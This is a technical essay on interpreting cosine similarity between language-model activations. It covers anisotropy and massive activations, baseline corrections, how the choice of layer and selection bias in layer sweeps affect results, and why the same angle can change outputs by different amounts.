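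Timkey and van Schijndel found that the large entries often determine which pairs of activations have higher cosines, in addition to raising the baseline. If those entries had the same value in every activation, the other dimensions would determine which pairs scored higher. The researchers removed the dimension that contributed most, recomputed the cosines, and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained. The new cosines explained 4.6% in layer 11 of BERT, 2.8% in XLNet's final layer, and 82% in GPT-2's final layer, where removing three dimensions lowered the figure to 23%. In the embeddings, before the first layer, the new cosines explained almost all of the variation in three of the four models.

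The problem is worse when the dimensions that dominate the cosine have little effect on the output. Timkey and van Schijndel set each dimension to zero in turn and measured the KL divergence from the original predictions. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the dimensions that dominated the cosine had almost no effect. The mismatch was smaller in BERT, where zeroing one of these dimensions often had more effect than zeroing an ordinary one. The dominant dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text, so two tokens could have a high cosine simply because each began a passage.

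Work on newer models mostly calls very large values "massive activations". *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces this research back to Timkey and van Schijndel, and finds that the large values first appear at one layer and then persist through the residual stream. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), a few early MLP blocks greatly amplify tokens whose vectors point in a certain trigger direction. After normalisation, the affected tokens have almost the same vector, whatever they were originally. Massive activations seem hard to prevent by changing the architecture. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), small models developed the same outlier at the start token even when they had a separate protected channel for their answer.

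The start token is a particular problem when activations are averaged over a prompt. Suppose its activation has length 1,000 and the other 99 tokens have activations of length 10. In the average, the start token contributes a vector of length 10, and the other tokens together contribute at most 9.9. Two unrelated prompts with the same start token would then have similar averages. The last-token activation and the response mean both exclude the start token, which is a good reason to prefer them to a prompt mean.

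Single dimensions dominate less in some current models. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured the share of variance in the most variable dimension and found 41% in GPT-2, 15% in Qwen2.5-7B and 3.2% in Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B has 4,096 dimensions, so even 3.2% is more than a hundred times an equal share.

Large entries can affect a model's behaviour. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) cites a finding by Macocco and colleagues (2025) that outlier dimensions in the last layer raise the scores of frequent tokens. It also notes that suppressing massive activations does not harm every model, so the effect of large entries on the output has to be checked in each model.

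### Baselines in different models

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, ran 10,000 prompts from Wikipedia articles through three models and averaged the cosine between the last-token activations of different prompts. This baseline was around 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, and around 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B. It changed little from layer to layer, except at the last layer, where it fell, most clearly in Pythia. They think the final normalisation is the likely cause of the drop.

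In the simple formula, a baseline of 0.2 means the shared mean is half as long as the input-dependent part, and a baseline of 0.8 means it is twice as long. A cosine of 0.85 would correspond to $c = (0.85-0.2)/0.8 = 0.81$ in the Llama model and $c = (0.85-0.8)/0.2 = 0.25$ in Pythia, so a threshold chosen on one model would not have the same meaning on the other.

The baseline can also vary for a single model. Parupudi's figure for Mistral-7B, also from last tokens, is 0.466, more than double the figure from Schulte and Rügamer. Parupudi used short sentences from seven datasets, and many of those sentences probably end in the same punctuation mark. The two studies may also differ in model version and layer. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports average cosines from the middle layers of UniAR, a model that handles both text and images. The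 average was 0.75 between two random text activations and still 0.65 between a text activation and an image activation.

| Model | Activations compared | Average cosine | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Last tokens of Wikipedia prompts | about 0.2 | Schulte and Rügamer |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Last tokens of Wikipedia prompts | about 0.2 | Schulte and Rügamer |
| Mistral-7B | Last tokens of short sentences | 0.466 | Parupudi |
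| Qwen2.5-7B | Last tokens of short sentences | 0.572 | Parupudi |
| Pythia-410M | Last tokens of short sentences | 0.580 | Parupudi |
| Pythia-6.9B | Last tokens of Wikipedia prompts | about 0.8 | Schulte and Rügamer |
| GPT-2, final layer | Random single tokens | 0.885 | Timkey and van Schijndel |
| GPT-2 | Averages over short sentences | 0.996 | Parupudi |

The last two rows show another expected effect. Averaging over tokens partly cancels the input-dependent parts and leaves the shared mean intact. If these parts were independent across 100 tokens, $s^2$ would shrink a hundredfold, and the baseline with $m=3$ and $s=1$ would rise from 0.90 to 0.999. Tokens in one response are far from independent, so the real increase is smaller, but response means will usually have a higher baseline than single tokens from the same model. As far as the studies describe their inputs, none of these figures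 come from inputs with a chat template, which would probably raise last-token baselines.

### Mean-centring

The simplest correction is to subtract the dataset's average activation from each activation. If the dataset is large, the average cosine between unrelated inputs is then close to zero. In a small dataset of $n$ inputs, the centred activations must sum to zero, so the average cosine between different inputs is about $-1/(n-1)$ if their activations have similar norms. With five prompts that is −0.25, which a researcher could mistake for a real opposition between the prompts. Taking the mean from a separate, larger set of inputs avoids this.

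Longer activations also have more influence on the mean, so *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* scales every activation to length 1 before centring. In one of its models, Emu3.5, text activations were about 19 times as long as image activations and would otherwise have dominated the comparison.

The choice of dataset matters more, because centring removes whatever the dataset's inputs have in common. For example, suppose the activations of two medical prompts both contain a component of length 3 shared by all text and a perpendicular component of length 1 shared by all medical text. Each activation also has its own component of length 1, perpendicular to all the others.

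| Vector subtracted | Cosine between the two prompts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.91 |
| Mean of general text | 0.50 |
| Mean of medical prompts | 0 |

All three values are correct. With the mean of general text subtracted, the cosine still reflects that both prompts are medical, whereas with the medical mean subtracted it reflects only how they differ from other medical prompts. A researcher who wants to know whether a model is in a generally harmful state would therefore lose much of the relevant signal by centring on a dataset of harmful prompts.

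In the simple formula, the raw cosine increases linearly with $c$, so centring cannot change how pairs rank, and a high baseline alone doesn't affect a Spearman correlation with behaviour. Real activations differ in length and in how far they extend along the mean, so in practice centring does change rankings, which can raise or lower the correlation. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, centring raised the overall correlation between the model's similarities and survey data on the groups from 0.185 to 0.301 at layer 17. But among groups of the same type, it lowered the correlation for all three types tested, in one case from 0.455 to 0.375, so the study kept the raw cosines.

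*From Associations to Activations* (2026) predicts the cosines between a model's activations for different words, using the model's word associations and other measures of similarity. Without centring, the predictions explained 50% of the variance on average, and centring made them modestly more accurate.

It also helps to check that a correction was applied. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) examined an earlier study of learned feature directions that claimed to have standardised its activations. The study's public code did not standardise them, so the shared mean stayed in the vectors and distorted the reported cosines between them.

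### Standardising and removing leading components

Standardising subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation. This stops a few highly variable dimensions from dominating the cosine, which centring alone cannot do. For example, if a dimension has a mean of 180 and a standard deviation of 20, a value of 200 becomes 1. But a dimension that varies by only 0.01 gets the same weight, even if all of that variation is noise.

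Timkey and van Schijndel tested how well the cosines between words matched human similarity ratings after each correction. Standardising did best overall. Centring helped in most models but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the large entries also had very high variance. They also tried replacing each entry with its rank within the vector, which needs no dataset. This helped at every layer, though often less than standardising. Human ratings don't measure model behaviour, so standardising may not be the best correction for predicting what a model will write.

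*Ablating Archetypes* objects that standardising depends on the coordinate system in which the model's weights are stored, and that this system is arbitrary for the residual stream. Rotating the space would change standardised cosines but not ordinary ones. The objection is reasonable, but the coordinates are not entirely arbitrary in trained models, because the learned gains in the normalisation step act on individual entries and the large values appear in fixed entries. Mahalanobis distance does not depend on the coordinate system, because it also accounts for how dimensions vary together.

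A third option is to remove the leading principal components, which are the directions along which a dataset varies most. After centring, this method subtracts each activation's projection onto the top few components. Mu and Viswanath, who introduced it for word vectors in 2018, suggested removing about one component per hundred dimensions, which would be around 41 in a 4,096-dimensional model. Timkey and van Schijndel found it generally effective, but the results depended heavily on the number removed, and no number helped much in GPT-2's final layer.

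Parupudi tested the method on 19 text-embedding models, measuring how well cosines correlated with sentence-similarity labels. In the nine models with the most variance in a single dimension, removing the ten leading components raised the average correlation from 0.324 to 0.417. In the other ten models, it lowered the correlation by 0.014, apparently because the leading components carried useful information there. In the first nine models, removing the leading components also closed 87% of the gap between the cosine and the best alternative measure, while removing ten random directions as a control had little effect on that gap.

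Researchers studying behaviour may want to keep the leading component. The Assistant Axis of Lu and colleagues points in a similar direction to the main axis of variation among roles, so removing the leading component of the role vectors would delete much of the difference between, for example, an assistant and a pirate.

*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) reviews evidence that anisotropy may help models generalise and that evenly spread activations can be incompatible with forming clusters. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (2021) questions whether evening out the space is useful at all. None of the corrections for anisotropy uses information about a model's output, and they do not close the gap between the cosine and a linear probe.

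### Reporting a cosine against baselines

The most informative way to present a cosine is alongside two others computed by the same procedure: the average for unrelated pairs, $U$, and the average for matched pairs, $M$. The result's position between them is

$$\frac{C-U}{M-U}$$

where $C$ is the observed cosine. It is 0 when the inputs are no more similar than unrelated ones, and 1 when they are as similar as matched ones.

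The baseline pairs should share everything the tested pair shares, except the property in question. For example, Kwon and colleagues compare a system prompt with the inoculation prompt on the same question. The repeated question raises the cosine by itself, so a suitable $U$ would come from unrelated system prompts on the same questions rather than random text. Paraphrases of the inoculation prompt could supply $M$. If the tested prompt scored 0.93, unrelated prompts 0.81 and paraphrases 0.98, its position would be 0.71. Identical prompts would not work as matched pairs for last-token activations, because their cosine is always 1.

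The spread of the baseline matters as well as its average. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compares the vectors that adjacent layers add to the stream, not whole activations. It counts a cosine below −0.1 as a sign that a layer is undoing the previous layer's work. To check this cutoff, it paired vectors from different tokens and found an average cosine of −0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.033, which puts the cutoff about three standard deviations below the average. Cosines between random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a standard deviation of only 0.016, so the cutoff would have looked about twice as strict if it had been judged against them.

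When $U$ is very high, numerical precision also matters. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which values between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart. If unrelated pairs score 0.98 and matched pairs 0.99, rounding can hide most of the difference, so the cosine should be computed in at least 32-bit precision.

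## How the choice of layer changes the result

The cosine similarity between two inputs' activations usually changes from layer to layer, because each layer adds something to both activations. Suppose a model receives the same question in English and in French. In the simplified example below, the first two coordinates represent the last word of the prompt, the third represents the meaning of the question, and the last two represent the word the model is about to write.

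| | English prompt | French prompt | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| After the middle layers | (1, 0, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 2, 0, 0) | 0.80 |
| After the last layers | (1, 0, 2, 3, 0) | (0, 1, 2, 0, 3) | 0.29 |

If the answer were a number, the model would be about to write the same token both times, and the final cosine would be 13/14, or about 0.93.

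The vectors in the example also grow, from length 1 to about 3.7. Real activations do the same. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) explains that they grow because the blocks keep adding to a stream that the model doesn't normalise between layers. Schulte and Rügamer measured this growth at the last token in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. The longer an activation is, the less the same addition changes its direction. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns an activation of length 2 by about 27 degrees, but an activation of length 20 by only about 3 degrees.

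How much a layer changes the residual stream's direction also depends on the input. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) gave models relational reasoning problems with varying numbers of steps and measured the cosine similarity between each layer's update and the stream it was added to. In the Pythia models, this similarity was noticeably lower for problems with more steps, which the paper interprets as more new computation. The results for other model families were less clear.

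### From the current token to the next one

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Lee and colleagues divide a model's layers into four stages, based partly on what happens when they delete or swap layers. The first layers combine tokens into words and phrases. The next group builds features of the text without making much progress towards a prediction. Later layers turn those features into candidate next tokens, and the last few remove features that are no longer needed.

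In the first layers, the cosine similarity between last-token activations depends mostly on whether the two prompts end in the same token. The model soon adds context to these activations. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes how early layers merge the fragments of a word into a representation of the whole word. Busigin and Pinter trace this merging to layer 1 of Llama 2-7B for English. Attention sends a signal from the earlier fragments to the last one, and the MLP block combines the signal with the last fragment's embedding.

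In *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) dispute that models build up meaning in such an orderly way. They merged the activations of each word's tokens into one vector partway through the network, then let the model finish. If the model already had a stable representation of each word at that layer, merging should do little harm. They tested only items the model had answered correctly before merging, on tasks such as naming a word from its definition. In Llama3-8B, averaging each word's tokens reduced accuracy by 25.0 percentage points near the first layer, 5.9 points a quarter of the way through and 3.4 points three quarters of the way through. Keeping only the last token's activation instead reduced accuracy by 94.6 points a quarter of the way through and 60.4 points three quarters of the way through. They conclude that models often still focus on individual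 tokens well into the intermediate layers.

Some of the improvement with depth is automatic, since merging other positions at the very end of the network can hardly affect a prediction made from the final position. The damage from keeping only last tokens also varied between models. A quarter of the way through the network, it was 88.5 points in Gemma-2B but about 18 in Qwen-3B. Still, the finding is compatible with Busigin and Pinter's. The last token of a word could represent the whole word from layer 1 onwards while later layers still use the word's other tokens. If so, a last-token activation from the first half of the network may lack information that the model still holds at other positions.

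Early layers can be the best place to measure properties that depend on particular words. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) trained linear probes for several kinds of social bias at every layer of GPT-2 Small and BERT-base. On its harder test, the best layer was layer 1 or 2 in five of eight combinations of model and bias, and it was never the last layer.

For more abstract properties, the middle layers look better. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (Shao, Wang and Fang, 2026) compared reasoning and mathematics questions in English, Chinese, French, Spanish and Hindi, using cosines between activations at the last token position in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct. For the same question in two languages, the average cosine rose to a plateau in the middle layers and fell in the last ones. For different questions in the same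 language, it fell and then rose.

Shao and colleagues interpret this as a move from language to abstract concepts and back. The late rise could also have a simpler cause. Questions from one dataset often call for the same kind of answer, so the model may be about to write the same first word for each. Schulte and Rügamer's nearly flat baseline came from Wikipedia prompts, which have no common answer format. The shape of the curve evidently depends on which inputs are compared, so a researcher can't assume that the middle layers will separate unrelated inputs especially well.

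In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) intervened on activations to find where they shift towards predicting the next token. They asked three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters 144 questions about which month falls a given number of months after another. Moving the starting month's activation towards that of a different month changed the answer mainly in the first two thirds of the layers. Moving the final token's activation towards one typical of a different answer worked mainly in the last third.

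They then used Wikipedia text to test whether the angle between two activations tracked the KL divergence between the two next-token predictions. At positions with different tokens, the angle and the divergence were unrelated in early layers and positively correlated in late ones. Where the token was always a full stop, the correlation rose gradually with depth. These results support Haim and McNamee's caution against interpreting angles in the same way at all depths, because differences between tokens can hide any relationship between the angle and the prediction in early layers.

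Software often returns the last layer's activation after the final normalisation, whose learned gains can change the cosine. Schulte and Rügamer leave the last layer out of most of their plots for this reason.

### Why similar neighbouring layers are not interchangeable

A single input's activation usually changes little from one layer to the next. Shao and colleagues found cosines above 0.95 between adjacent layers late in the network (from layer 23 to layer 28 in one case) and call such layers idle. *OrthoRank* (2025) also found high similarity between adjacent layers in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, but the small changes added up until the final activation had a low cosine with the early ones. The start token's direction, however, hardly changed after an early layer. If each layer turned the activation in a new direction, with a cosine of 0.95 between adjacent layers, the cosine with the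 starting point would be $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$ after ten layers and 0.24 after 28.

Moving the comparison by one layer can change how similar two inputs look. Suppose both activations are $(10, 0)$ at layer 23, and layer 24 changes them to $(10, 2)$ and $(10, -2)$. The cosine between the two inputs falls from 1 to 0.92, and a linear probe that uses the second coordinate, which could not tell them apart at layer 23, now separates them perfectly. Yet each activation has a cosine of 0.98 with its previous value, so the layer appears to change very little.

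If a layer turns two activations by an angle $\theta$ each, the angle between them can change by up to $2\theta$. An adjacent-layer cosine of 0.95 corresponds to a turn of about 18 degrees, so the cosine between two inputs' activations could fall from 1 to 0.81 across one such layer. In practice the two activations will often turn in similar directions and the cosine will change less, but high adjacent-layer similarity doesn't guarantee this.

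Lawson and colleagues have evidence that the contents of the stream can change between layers even where its direction is fairly stable. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, on all layers of the Pythia models at once. For a single token, a feature was often active at only one layer, and that layer varied between tokens. They had expected features to stay active once they switched on, because activations at neighbouring layers were similar. The method may exaggerate how often features switch off. The autoencoder keeps a fixed number of features per activation, so a feature can drop out simply because others have grown larger. Features stayed active across more layers in larger models.

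### Where a difference appears and where it has an effect

The direction for a behavioural trait may change most at a different layer from the model's activations as a whole. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) computed persona vectors at every layer for six traits, including evil, sycophancy and humour, and took cosines between each trait's vectors at different layers. The direction changed gradually at first, then sharply after the attention block of layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B, and then stayed stable through the last layer.

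To check whether these layers were just general turning points in the network, the researchers repeated the analysis with average activations from responses to 1,000 ordinary questions. Those activations changed sharply at other layers. In Llama, they showed no marked change where the persona vectors did, although in Qwen the two patterns were somewhat similar. So a plot of how a model's activations change with depth is a poor guide to where a persona forms.

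Steering gave causal support, since adding a persona vector to the output of an attention block greatly increased the trait only at certain layers, particularly those identified from the cosines. The single turning point may not be universal, because the persona vectors in Gemma-3-12B shifted sharply several times. *Comparing representation vectors between llama 2 base and chat*, an informal experiment with Llama 2 7B, found a roughly similar pattern, in which directions representing behaviours such as sycophancy and myopia varied more smoothly between layers after about layer 11.

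These results all concern differences between averages. A raw cosine between two activations also reflects everything the inputs share, so it might change much less at the turning point. But if the aim is to compare how strongly two system prompts induce a persona in Llama-3.1-8B, a cosine at layer 10 is taken before the persona's direction has stabilized for the rest of the network.

A probe can also detect a property well before the property affects the output. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, had Llama 3.3 70B play both sides in 28 conversations about planning a research project. The characters ranged from a high-school student to a professor, and their expertise showed only in how they wrote. Probes on the activation just before the model's next turn identified the partner's expertise best at layer 8 of 80, with 0.79 accuracy (chance was 0.25). By layer 40, their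 accuracy was close to chance.

Okamoto and Sarti took pairs of conversations that differed in one character's expertise and patched one conversation by adding the difference between the pair's activations at a single layer. They then measured how far the patch moved a probe's output at the last layer towards the other conversation. The effect was 0.01 at layer 8 and 0.86 at layer 36, on a scale where 1 is a complete shift. The cosine between the patched and unpatched final-layer activations, which doesn't require a probe, also depended on the layer. It hardly changed when they patched the first layers, but fell to about 0.60 when they patched around layer 32. Late patches also replaced about a third of the five most likely next tokens, while patches at layer 8 replaced almost none.

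Part of this rise comes from the test itself. At the last layer, adding the full difference reproduces the other conversation's activation exactly, so the effect must be 1. If a patch changes only the position before the response, later layers can still retrieve the original information from the rest of the conversation. The near-zero effect at layer 8 therefore suggests that this one activation doesn't determine the outcome. It is weaker evidence that the model isn't yet using the partner's expertise. With one model and 28 conversations, the exact layers are also uncertain. Still, the layer where two groups of inputs are easiest to tell apart may be a bad choice for predicting what the model will do.

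### Ways of choosing a layer

The easiest option is to follow convention and use the middle layer, as Lu and colleagues mostly do for roles. This takes no extra computation, and luck can't influence the choice because the researcher makes it without looking at any results. However, the middle layer doesn't correspond to the same stage of processing in every model. In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 comes after the persona shift that Izawa and colleagues found at layer 14, but in the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B, layer 14 comes well before the shift at layer 20. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) lists ten lie-detection probes on the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B, at layers ranging from 18 to 36, all before the middle.

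Another option is to try many layers on the behaviour of interest and keep the one that predicts it best. This is useful because the best layer varies with the behaviour. Kwon and colleagues found different best layers for misalignment and for writing in capitals, and agreement on the next token tends to peak near the next-to-last layer. Testing only some of the layers saves computation. According to Izawa and colleagues, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested every fourth layer to find the best one for steering. For most traits, the best was layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B, the same layer as the persona shift, and layer 16 in Llama-3.1-8B, two layers after the shift. However, the chosen layer's score will usually be too high if it comes from the same data used to choose the layer.

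### How a sweep inflates a correlation

Suppose a researcher has 20 system prompts, each with an average cosine and a rate of misaligned responses, and the two are in truth unrelated. At one layer chosen in advance, the correlation has an expected value of 0 and a standard error of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{19}} \approx 0.23$$

Now suppose the researcher tries ten layers whose correlations are independent of each other. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.23, the best correlation will therefore average $1.54 \times 0.23 \approx 0.35$, even though the true correlation is zero at every layer. If the researcher accepts strong correlations of either sign, the largest will average about 0.43 in absolute value. The chance that at least one of the ten layers passes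 the usual 5% significance test is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

More prompts reduce the problem faster than fewer layers do. The table gives the expected best correlation when no relation exists.

| Independent layers tried | 20 prompts | 50 prompts | 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

Each system prompt contributes one point to the correlation, so the sample size is the number of system prompts. Asking 1,000 questions under each of 20 system prompts makes each point more precise but still leaves only 20 points.

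Neighbouring layers usually rank the prompts in similar ways, so sweeping a 32-layer model amounts to fewer than 32 independent tests. The effective number is hard to guess, but a permutation test doesn't require it. The researcher shuffles the behaviour scores among the prompts, reruns the entire sweep and records the best correlation, repeating these steps perhaps a thousand times. If many of the shuffled sweeps give a best correlation at least as high as the real one, the real correlation is weak evidence of a relation.

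Selecting the layer on separate data removes the bias. Let $r_B(l)$ be the correlation at layer $l$ on a new set of prompts $B$, and let $l^*$ be the layer that did best on the original set $A$. With no true relation, every layer has an expected correlation of 0 on $B$. Because $B$ had no influence on the choice,

$$E[r_B(l^*)] = \sum_l P(l^* = l)\,E[r_B(l)] = 0$$

If there is a real relation, the result on $B$ is a fair estimate of its strength at the chosen layer, though that layer may not be the best one. Splitting 20 prompts into two sets of ten raises the standard error of each correlation from 0.23 to 0.33. The two sets are independent only if their system prompts differ, because new questions under the same 20 system prompts would carry over much of the same chance variation.

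*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses the layer for its probes before using the evaluation sets. It scores all 32 layers by cross-validation on the training data and takes the earliest layer with the highest score. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) uses cross-validation to test on all of its data. It splits its words into three groups and tests each group at the layer that did best on the other two. Reporting the best layer instead would have made its probes look only 0.001 to 0.019 more accurate. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) also reports negligible bias from selection, for probes of whether an answer is correct, but it compares a nested selection procedure with a fixed setting, not with the best result of a sweep.

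The bias can be much larger when the data are noisy. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which studies models of brain recordings, found that choosing the layer on the test data inflated the peak score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In 9 of 36 cases, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the output layer but did worse when the layer was chosen on separate data. The same statistical problem arises with language models, and a correlation over 20 prompts is probably closer to this noisy case than to a probe with plenty of training examples.

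Choosing a layer on separate data can still lead to a poor choice if those data don't resemble the data of interest. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, the standard validation procedure picked layers 4 and 5 for two of the ten probes. The paper calls these layers unusually early and uses layers 22 and 36, selected on role-play data, for its main results. For one of the probes, moving from layer 4 to layer 22 raised the AUROC from 0.645 to 0.862 in one evaluation but lowered it from 0.520 to 0.170 in another.

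### One layer or the whole curve

Keeping the layer fixed makes cosines comparable across conditions. If one system prompt scores 0.93 and another 0.88 against the same reference at layer 16, the difference can't come from the baseline changing with depth, as it could if each prompt were measured at its own best layer. With a fixed layer, a researcher can also choose a threshold once and apply it to new inputs.

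Measuring similarity at one layer misses differences that arise at other layers. Two prompts can have nearly the same activation at layer 12 and then diverge when a later attention block brings in information from other positions. Other prompts can differ at layer 12 in ways that later layers cancel out.

Combining all layers into one number doesn't fully solve this. Liu and colleagues join the activations from every layer into one long vector and then look for the main directions of variation. The cosine between two such vectors $A$ and $B$ is a weighted sum of the cosines at the individual layers:

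$$\cos(A,B) = \sum_l \frac{\|a_l\|\,\|b_l\|}{\|A\|\,\|B\|}\,\cos(a_l,b_l)$$

Joining the activations from all layers into one vector and taking a single cosine gives the last layers the most weight, because activations grow with depth. A layer where both activations have length 10 counts a hundred times as much as one where both have length 1. Scaling every activation to length 1 first gives each layer equal weight, but the result is then the average of the layers' cosines, which can hide a sharp change at a few layers.

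A single layer is enough when the researcher chose it in advance and only wants to compare conditions there. The full similarity curve across layers is needed if the layer came from a sweep, if the claim is about where in the model something happens, or if the study compares models of different depths. The curve is also useful when the order of conditions might change with depth, since a prompt that is closer to the reference than another at layer 10 may be further from it at layer 25. Each plot should include the baseline for unrelated inputs, since that can change with depth too.

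## Why the same angle can have a small or a large effect on the output

Two pairs of activations can have the same cosine similarity even though the model's output differs much more within one pair than within the other. This is because cosine similarity measures the angle between two activations but not the direction in which they differ, and some differences affect the output far more than others.

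### The final layer

The last step, from the final activation to the logits, is simple enough to work out exactly. Each logit is the dot product of the normalised activation with one token's unembedding vector. If the learned gains count as part of the unembedding vectors, the distance between two RMS-normalised activations $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ with $d$ entries is

$$\|\hat b - \hat a\| = \sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{2(1-\cos)}$$

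For $d = 4096$ and a cosine of 0.99, this is $64 \times 0.1414$, or about 9.05.

Suppose the model is choosing between "hot" and "salty" as the next word, based on the gap between their logits. Let $w$ be the unembedding vector of "hot" minus that of "salty". Going from $\hat a$ to $\hat b$ changes the gap by $w \cdot (\hat b - \hat a)$. If $w$ has length 1 and the change points along it, the gap moves by the full 9.05, and it must go from −4.53 to 4.53 or the reverse. If it goes from −4.53 to 4.53 and no other word is likely, the probability of "hot" rises from about 1% to 99%.

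If the change points in a random direction instead, its component along $w$ is typically only $9.05/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.14. A shift of that size would raise the probability of "hot" from 50% to about 53.5%.

| Cosine | Largest possible change in the gap | Typical change for a random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 0.91 | 0.014 |
| 0.999 | 2.86 | 0.045 |
| 0.99 | 9.05 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 28.6 | 0.45 |

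A pair with a cosine of 0.9999 can therefore differ more in its output than a pair with a cosine of 0.9. The largest change is always $\sqrt{d}$ times the typical random one, so this gap grows with model width. Most real pairs fall between the two. If two prompts call for different answers, their final activations must differ along directions that separate those answers, but they can also differ in many ways that hardly affect any likely token.

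The effect also depends on the current prediction, and the same difference between activations matters most when the model is undecided. With two possible tokens, raising the gap between their logits by 1 takes a probability of 50% to 73%, but a probability of 99% only to 99.6%. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) approximates the change in the output probabilities as the change in the hidden state multiplied by a matrix of sensitivities, the Jacobian, which depends on both the output weights and the current distribution.

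### Differences in length

At the final layer, an activation's length has no effect on the output, but at earlier layers, adding the same update rotates a short activation more than a long one.

The activations $(1, 0)$ and $(10, 0)$ have a cosine of 1. After normalisation they are practically identical, so an MLP block adds the same update to both. If the update is $(0, 1)$, the results are $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 1)$, with a cosine of

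$$\frac{1 \times 10 + 1 \times 1}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{101}} \approx 0.77$$

Two activations can thus have a perfect cosine at the chosen layer and clearly different directions one layer later.

Such a large difference in length is probably unusual, except between the start token and ordinary ones. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) argues that normalisation confines activations to a narrow range of lengths, so that they differ mostly in direction. It cites an experiment by Vardhan and Sai Teja (2026), who changed the direction of hidden states while holding their length fixed. These changes affected behaviour far more than comparable changes in length did.

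### How later layers amplify or absorb a difference

A difference at an earlier layer has to pass through the rest of the network before it reaches the output. If the difference $\Delta x_l$ is small, the resulting difference at the last layer $L$ is approximately

$$\Delta x_L \approx J\,\Delta x_l$$

where the Jacobian $J$ now gives the change in each entry of the last activation per unit of change in each entry at layer $l$.

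The activations $(100, 10, 0)$ and $(100, 0, 10)$ both have a cosine similarity of 0.995 with $(100, 0, 0)$. If the later layers multiply a difference in the second coordinate by 5 and a difference in the third by 0.05, the first activation's output differs from the original's by 50 units and the second's by 0.5.

*Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports that a small number of directions at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B account for most of the effect on the final layer. This result comes from a Jacobian averaged over many contexts. If a direction pushes the output one way in some contexts and the opposite way in others, its effects partly cancel, so the average may understate how many directions matter for a particular prompt.

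### Perturbations of equal size

Researchers have tested the effect of direction by replacing activations with altered versions at a controlled distance or angle from the originals. Much of the early work used GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and a 768-dimensional residual stream.

Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, compared the errors in sparse autoencoders' reconstructions of activations with random errors of the same size. Gurnee replaced the activations at one layer with their reconstructions, across 2 million tokens of text, and measured the KL divergence from the original next-token predictions. The baselines were random vectors that matched the reconstruction's distance from the original activation, and others that matched its cosine similarity to the original.

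The reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much divergence as random vectors at the same distance, depending on the layer. Random vectors matched on cosine instead of distance had about the same effect, so the gap remained. It also remained when Gurnee replaced the activation of just one token. But individual results varied widely, and many reconstructions caused no more divergence than an average random vector.

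Gurnee also rescaled each activation to the length of its reconstruction while keeping its original direction. This had almost no effect on the model's predictions, which is further evidence that comparing only directions loses little. However, the test covers only the shrinkage that autoencoders cause, not a tenfold difference in length.

One explanation Gurnee offered was that the random baseline might be unfair. If the activations occupy only 500 of 1,000 dimensions and the model mostly ignores the other 500, a random vector puts about half its squared length into the ignored dimensions, while the autoencoder's error may lie mostly in the dimensions the model uses.

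In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) tested this with better baselines on the same model. One baseline perturbed activations along the difference between two random vectors, drawn with the same mean and covariance as real activations. The other used the difference between two real activations from unrelated text. At equal distance, both types of perturbation generally caused about as much divergence as the autoencoder errors, and nearly the same amount at layer 6, though there was still considerable variation between layers.

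The finding that autoencoder errors are unusually harmful is therefore much weaker than it first appeared. But the effect of a perturbation still depends on its direction, since perturbations spread evenly over all directions had much less effect than the others at the same distance. The difference between two prompts' activations is more like the realistic baselines, so a given angle probably matters more in practice than in experiments with evenly spread noise.

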